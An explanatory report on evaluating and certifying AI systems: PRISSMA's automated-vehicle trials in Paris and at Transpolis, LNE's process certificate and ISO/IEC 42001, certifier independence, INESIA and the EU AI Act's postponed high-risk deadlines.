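In the fourth step, evaluators test the system in the environment where it will be used. They can't stage events there, such as a cyclist running a red light, so they drive and wait for the listed scenarios to occur. They treat the vehicle as a black box and compare its behaviour with the regulation's criteria, while a safety driver is ready to take over.

PRISSMA ran a road test in autumn 2023 on a route of about 2.5 km between the Austerlitz, Lyon and Bercy railway stations. The vehicle was a Range Rover Evoque that the car-parts maker Valeo had modified for automated driving in dense city traffic. Jonville, Maisonobe and colleagues report in *POC implementation in real conditions* that it drove for 8 hours and 48 minutes, 79% of the time in automated mode. Staff at Cerema watched the videos, noted every stop and sharp slowdown, and matched events to 15 scenarios.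 They kept 35 events and lacked the time to analyse others they could have used. Some recordings were unusable because there was no matching record of whether the car or the driver was in control.

That is little more than two events per scenario. Even if the car had handled both correctly, this would rule out only failure rates above 78%, by the same calculation that gives 3/n for long series.

The Paris transport operator RATP tested a second system on the same route, using software to analyse pictures from roadside cameras and alert a control room. Over three weeks, staff confirmed 148 of 151 traffic-jam alerts and 28 of 29 crowd alerts, but only 19 of 29 obstacle alerts. Reflections on wet ground caused some of the false ones. Because staff checked only the alerts the software raised, they could not find out how many obstacles it had missed. For a vehicle that relies on the alerts, a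 missed obstacle is a worse error than a false alert. The partners had wanted to send the alerts to the car but did not reach that stage.

The trial as a whole only partly reached its dry run, the phase in which a transport service normally runs as planned but without passengers. Arbaretier and colleagues cite limited time and resources, and the slow work of sorting videos by hand.

The results also did not give the partners a rule for deciding when a vehicle has passed. Jonville and colleagues ask how much data an evaluation needs, what success rate would be acceptable and who should set it. The white paper suggests one possible principle, that the system should be at least as safe overall as a human driver in an equivalent situation, but gives no figure. It also says that safety cannot be proved exactly because the number of possible situations is infinite, so it adds audits of the development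 process. Jonville and colleagues also propose that a driving-licence inspector could ride along. An inspector might notice hesitant or aggressive driving that the metrics don't capture, but Avrin's objection to short driving tests for automated vehicles would apply here too.

### Updates and the assumption of a finished system

The last part of the method begins after the service opens. The operator has to record unexpected situations, find the cause of any unacceptable behaviour, correct it and install the new version securely. This is routine for a worn brake, but correcting a neural network's behaviour at one junction may change how the vehicle behaves at many others that it used to handle well.

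Engineers call the absence of such side effects non-regression. Methods for proving it are improving, according to the white paper, but can't yet be applied directly in practice. Simulators aren't faithful enough to prove it either, so evaluators have to confirm corrections in the real world. The white paper estimates that testing and approval can take six months to a year for each update. Until a correction is approved, an operator who finds a dangerous fault would have to restrict or suspend the service, or run it with the fault. Automatically detecting that a vehicle has left its domain of use would help an operator restrict the service, but this technology was still at the prototype stage.

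Arbaretier and colleagues base the whole method on the stated assumption that the AI components work and have already been validated, that their training is finished, and that their algorithms are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same response. This excludes a vehicle that keeps learning in service, since it would no longer be the one the evaluators tested. It also excludes software with a random element, such as a generative model that may answer the same question differently each time.

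Simulation is more efficient when the system being tested is deterministic, because each scene needs to be run only once. Staff at Transpolis put one short video through a traffic-light detector five times and got identical results. But the simulator has to be deterministic too, and Piperno and colleagues warn that rounding in calculations or parallel processing can prevent this. Determinism helps much less on a track, because the lighting, the car's exact position and the sensor noise are never quite the same. Even a deterministic car can therefore behave differently in what looks like the same test, as the Zoe did.

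### The proofs of concept that LNE had announced

In its 2021 activity report, LNE announced that PRISSMA would end in 2024 with two proofs of concept, one on autonomous shuttles and one on delivery droids, to confirm that the procedure and tools suited the approval strategy. The partners tested a Valeo delivery robot on UTAC's tracks and included a shuttle in their simulations. But the Paris trial used a robotaxi prototype, and the white paper lists applying the method to a complete system as future work.

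At Transpolis, the plan was for a shuttle to cross a junction with traffic lights, using both a camera and radio messages from the lights. No sufficiently mature system was available, so the team instead fitted a Ford Focus with a Comma 3X, an American driver-assistance device with an experimental traffic-light function. In one of 20 trials, the car stopped at red and set off again at green. In the other 19, it stopped at the line and then crossed regardless of the light's colour.

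The white paper recommends presenting the method to the United Nations working groups that draft international rules for automated driving. In their part of the test report, written in 2024, UTAC's engineers reported that neither the regulators nor the consumer programme Euro NCAP was working on precise track tests for AI-based vehicles. They expected the discussions with governments and manufacturers to take a long time.

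## Certifying the development process, and who should certify

PRISSMA's trials produced too few runs to establish a failure rate, and its partners did not think more runs would fully solve the problem. According to Arbaretier and colleagues, nobody can prove exactly that an automated transport system is safe, partly because situations on the road vary endlessly. They add that some methods can deal with infinitely many situations, but only under assumptions that are extremely restrictive compared with reality and that engineers have to justify case by case.

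The partners therefore wanted auditors to examine how the manufacturer works as well as how the vehicle behaves. An auditor asks who is responsible for what, how the engineers handle AI components, which tools they use and how they keep track of versions. Suppose a shuttle passes every test, but the manufacturer can't establish which version of the pedestrian detector was installed that day. The results may belong to a detector that is no longer in the vehicle, which an audit would reveal but more test runs would not. Tests are still needed, because an audit would not reveal that the detector misses cyclists at dusk. The United Nations method on which PRISSMA built combines simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit and monitoring in service.

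Records of the process are also useful after an accident. Arbaretier and colleagues want investigators to find the stage of engineering that let the fault through. The domain of use may have been defined too narrowly, a scenario may have been missing from the library, or a simulator may have given optimistic results. Investigators can trace the fault only if the engineers wrote down their choices at the time.

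### LNE's certificate

LNE began work on a certificate for AI development before PRISSMA started. In October 2020 it set up a working group that included Orange, Thales, Schneider Electric and several smaller companies, according to ActuIA. It published a trial version of the standard, invited comments until 21 May 2021 and launched the certificate that summer. *AI Processes Certification* (Delaborde, 2023) lists seven meetings of the group and a round of mock audits.

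The certificate is voluntary and applies to AI that uses machine learning, alone or with expert rules, in any sector. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* defines the four processes that the standard covers. The right-hand column lists some of the requirements from Delaborde's slides.

| Process | Purpose | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Turn a need into functional specifications | Agree acceptance criteria with the customer; analyse the risks |
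| Development | Turn the specifications into a version ready for evaluation | Check that data are representative and that training and test data are independent |
| Evaluation | Verify before deployment that the system meets the specifications | Document the protocol and metrics; separate the roles of developer and evaluator |
| Maintenance | Keep the system in line with the specifications in service | Control any learning after deployment; inform users and collect their feedback |

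The separation of roles has the same purpose as PRISSMA's rule that the evaluators, not the manufacturer, propose the scenarios. The standard sets objectives and leaves the technical solution to the company, which has to document and justify its choices. This lets LNE apply the same standard to a bank and a road builder, but the auditor has to rely heavily on judgement because the standard sets no required number of images or maximum error rate.

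LNE first studies the company's documents and then audits it on site. The auditors record any failures to meet the standard, the company responds, and a committee decides whether to grant the certificate. LNE carries out follow-up audits after 12 and 24 months, and a renewal audit every three years. A company that releases a new version every week will release about 50 between two audits. The auditor can check the release procedure and perhaps a few of the versions, but not all.

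### What a buyer can conclude from it

The first company to obtain the certificate was Axionable, an AI consultancy with 50 employees in Paris and Montreal. LNE audited its method for running projects from design to launch. ActuIA reported that LNE verified how the company worked rather than the results it obtained. Axionable credited the audit with making it more efficient and reducing its risks, but the article gives no figures. The company had belonged to the working group that wrote the standard, as is normal in standardisation, so its audit is a weak test of how demanding the standard is for an outsider. The DataLab of the bank Crédit Agricole later obtained the certificate for its own project method, and its managers called it an essential step in preparing for the European Union's AI Act.

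The certificate doesn't show a buyer how well a particular system works. Suppose two companies sell software that finds cracks in roads. One agreed with its customer that the software should find 70% of cracks, and the other agreed on 95%. If both used independent test data, had separate people do the testing and met their targets, both can hold the certificate.

LNE's scheme partly addresses this with a product sheet that lists the intended use, domain of use, performance and known risks. The buyer in the example would find the 70% and the 95% there. But those figures come from each company's own evaluation. LNE audits how the company measures performance but does not repeat the measurements.

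LNE's Delaborde wrote that the scheme is "not meant to certify the AI product itself". Stéphane Jourdain, who heads LNE's division for testing in medical environments, told DirectIndustry that the certificate does not imply that the AI is effective, safe or ethical, and called it "a starting point but far from sufficient". The claims in LNE's sales material are stronger. *Certification de processus pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a 2024 brochure, offers the certificate to buyers as an objective basis for comparing suppliers. LNE's *ISO 42001 certification* goes further, stating that certification reliably demonstrates the levels of performance, robustness, ethics and explainability that AI products achieve. Jourdain is right, because the standard sets no required level for any of these. Customers have been confused too. LNE's publicity quotes a manager at the road builder Colas who speaks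 of having certified the company's Infracare product.

Delaborde gave reasons for not certifying products: requirements differ between sectors, testing is expensive and test methods are lacking. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the Austrian certifier TÜV Austria and a machine-learning institute at the University of Linz, nevertheless proposed a certification process and an audit catalogue for machine-learning applications themselves. A buyer learns more from a certificate for one application, but the certifier has to start again for the next, whereas an audit of the development process covers all the projects that a company runs in the same way.

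Process certification is still useful to someone who tests the product. Chiaroni's plan to replace some tests with design evidence requires an independent check of that evidence. An LNE auditor does part of that check by confirming that the test data were independent and that the developers did not evaluate their own work.

### The international standard for AI management

LNE also certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to agrifoodTEF's *Certification of Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) of ISO/IEC 42001*, this certificate covers how an organisation governs its use or development of AI, including risk management, AI impact assessments and supplier control. An insurer that buys all its AI from others can obtain it. LNE's own certificate is for companies that develop, supply or integrate AI. It covers the technical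 work in more detail, such as how they divide their data and check for overfitting, which is when a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones.

Both certifications have the same audit cycle, and LNE recommends taking them together. A company with both has shown that it manages AI responsibly and develops it methodically, but a buyer still needs test results for the product.

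### Official labels or private ones

In a 2022 interview, Chiaroni and Arno Pons of the think tank Digital New Deal told ActuIA who they thought should give out such labels. They were discussing the think tank's report *Trusted AI, a strategic opportunity for digital and industrial sovereignty*, which makes 18 proposals. They answered jointly, so the views below belong to both men.

Chiaroni and Pons preferred official or state labels to labels that companies award themselves, which they argued make monopolistic companies even more opaque. A company that writes its own criteria can leave out whatever it does badly, and outsiders have no way to check the rest. They wanted a chain of trust with a "separation of powers" between the bodies at each stage. Charters would set out values, regulations would become harmonised standards, and audit, certification and investigation would complement each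 other. They also wanted a European counterpart of LNE or of NIST, the American standards institute, to issue labels for the whole EU and have influence beyond it.

Their motives were partly commercial and political. They presented trusted AI as an opportunity for European industry to win markets from the large American platforms, and contrasted it with both American and Chinese AI. In the interview, they did not address the risk that a body supposed to help European companies win markets would have a reason to be lenient with them. Such a body would need protection from governments as well as from the companies it certifies.

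France already separates some of these roles in automated road transport. The organisations responsible for a service must demonstrate that it is safe, and one or more approved independent bodies must assess the demonstration and give an opinion before the service can open. AI in general has no such arrangement, and LNE itself combines several of the roles that Chiaroni and Pons wanted to keep apart. It wrote the standard for its process certificate with the working group, audits companies against it, tests AI products and sits on French, European and international standards committees. A European body modelled on LNE would therefore need to be split up, or at least divided internally, to meet Chiaroni and Pons's principle of separating these roles.

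In October 2022, ActuIA reported that Confiance.ai was partnering with the German association VDE to create another label, a Franco-German one for trusted and responsible AI.

### Cost and independence

Small companies may find certification too expensive. LNE prices its certificate case by case. For compliance with the AI Act, Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional costs per system for certain high-risk systems. The upper figure is 8% of annual sales for a start-up that earns €500,000 a year from its product, but less than 0.1% for a company that earns €50 million. A company with only one data scientist also has to pay somebody else to evaluate its models, while two data scientists can evaluate each other's.

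LNE's first certificate went to a company of 50 people, which suggests that companies of that size can manage the process. Jourdain said that small and medium-sized companies would typically pay 20 to 40% less for tests at LNE's LEIA laboratory because of European funding, but he offered this discount only for testing, not for certification. He put the cost of the laboratory's projection room at around €1.5 million, far more than a start-up could spend on its own. Small companies also need a say in the requirements, since large companies may write rules that only they can easily follow. In December 2021 the start-up association France Digitale, AFNOR and Chiaroni's office, the SGPI, issued a joint press release on bringing start-ups and smaller technology companies into AI standardisation.

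The other objection concerns LNE's independence. LNE describes itself as the only organisation in France that offers both testing and certification of AI. A laboratory that earns money from testing a company's products may hesitate to refuse it a certificate. Jourdain's answer, which was about testing, was that LNE has a duty of impartiality. It can test a system without seeing its code, usually acquires its own test data because a client's may be biased, and diagnoses problems without prescribing solutions. These are good safeguards for the measurement, but they don't stop the client from choosing what to measure. Jourdain acknowledged that LNE can't insist on a safety test when the law doesn't require one.

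Advising a company threatens a certifier's independence more than testing does, because an auditor who has helped to build a management system then judges her own work. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, forbids them to provide consulting on AI management systems to the clients they certify. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces the clause in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). The clause allows staff to teach public courses, but does not extend this to training for a particular client. On its ISO/IEC 42001 page, LNE offers companies help in understanding and implementing the requirements, as well as a practice audit, to improve their chances of certification. Giving a company this help and then certifying it would be hard to reconcile with the clause. The page does not explain how LNE keeps the two services apart,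 and it may predate ISO/IEC 42006, which appeared in 2025.

### INESIA and the AI Act

Before the Digital New Deal report, a government-commissioned report by the mathematician Cédric Villani had already proposed recognising LNE as the competent authority for AI evaluation. President Macron announced a new evaluation centre in May 2024, and INESIA followed in January 2025, with LNE as only one of its four members. According to LNE, INESIA's three missions are evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models and supporting regulation, which do not include issuing labels. INESIA is also a national institute, though it belongs to an international network of AI safety institutes, so it is at most a partial version of what Chiaroni and Pons proposed.

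Much of the demand for LNE's services now depends on the AI Act. The Act puts the strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment or education and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The requirements were due to apply to the first group, listed in the Act's Annex III, in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus package. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from August 2028 for the remaining high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system still took effect on 2 August 2026.

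The obligations for Annex III systems, such as risk management, data governance and human oversight, stay the same. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Smaller organisations did get some simpler obligations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

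The delay gives standards committees more time. A provider's system is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements if it follows a harmonised European standard whose reference the EU has published. In 2024, Arbaretier and colleagues complained that such standards were missing, and the Commission later gave their lateness as a reason for proposing the delay. LNE belongs to JTC 21, the European committee drafting them. Neither LNE's own process standard nor ISO/IEC 42001 gives a provider this presumption, and JTC 21 has drafted a separate standard for quality management under the Act. LNE's two certificates can therefore help a company prepare, but they do not prove that it complies.

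LNE also offers to assess systems against the Act's requirements and to help providers document them, which it says makes it easier for a notified body, a certifier designated by a member state, to validate them. But the Act requires an outside body in fewer cases than Chiaroni and Pons would probably have liked. For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system. The main exception is some biometric systems. The Act's requirements reach vehicles by another route, the EU's rules on vehicle approval, so the 2028 date does not by itself create a test for a shuttle like those PRISSMA considered.

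### General-purpose models

LNE developed its methods for systems with a defined task, such as finding weeds or pedestrians. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can translate contracts, write software or give medical advice. The Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026).

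Jourdain expected the basic steps of an evaluation to stay the same for generative AI: define the task, collect and annotate test data, run the system and score the results. He thought the methods within each step would have to change. Keeping the same steps works best when a company uses a general-purpose model for one narrow task. Suppose an insurer uses one to sort claims into five categories. The insurer can fix the model version and the instructions, have experts classify 1,000 claims and calculate precision and recall, as LNE does for a weeding robot.

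Even then, PRISSMA's assumption that the same input always gives the same response may not hold. If the model sorts 10% of the claims wrongly in a single run, it may always fail on the same 100 claims, or it may fail about one time in ten on every claim. The insurer could send those 100 claims to a person, but that would not help if the errors were spread evenly. The evaluator has to run each claim several times to find out how the errors are distributed.

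Auditing the process is harder. Jourdain said that LNE checks, for example, whether the training data differed from the test data. The insurer did not train the model and may not know what its supplier trained it on. It can still keep the two separate by testing on claims it received after the supplier finished training, provided nobody has published them. But it can't show an auditor that the supplier's data were representative, and it has to repeat its tests when the supplier replaces the model.

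For the model as a whole, there is no domain of use from which to draw representative cases, so an overall failure rate has no clear meaning. An evaluator can still test what the model is able to do. Arbaretier and colleagues describe a tradition of "best-case" evaluation, common for generative AI, in which testers look for the instructions that bring out a model's best performance. They warn that this can't ensure the safety of a critical system, and that is true of a shuttle, which has to work every time. But best-case evaluation suits the question of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, since even one success in 100 attempts may be cause for concern. Failing to find a capability is weaker evidence than finding one, because another tester may find better instructions.

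The Act connects the two kinds of evaluation when a company adapts a model. According to Mills, a company that repurposes somebody else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's obligations. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would therefore have to meet the requirements for that use from December 2027, even if the chatbot's developer had thoroughly tested the underlying model.
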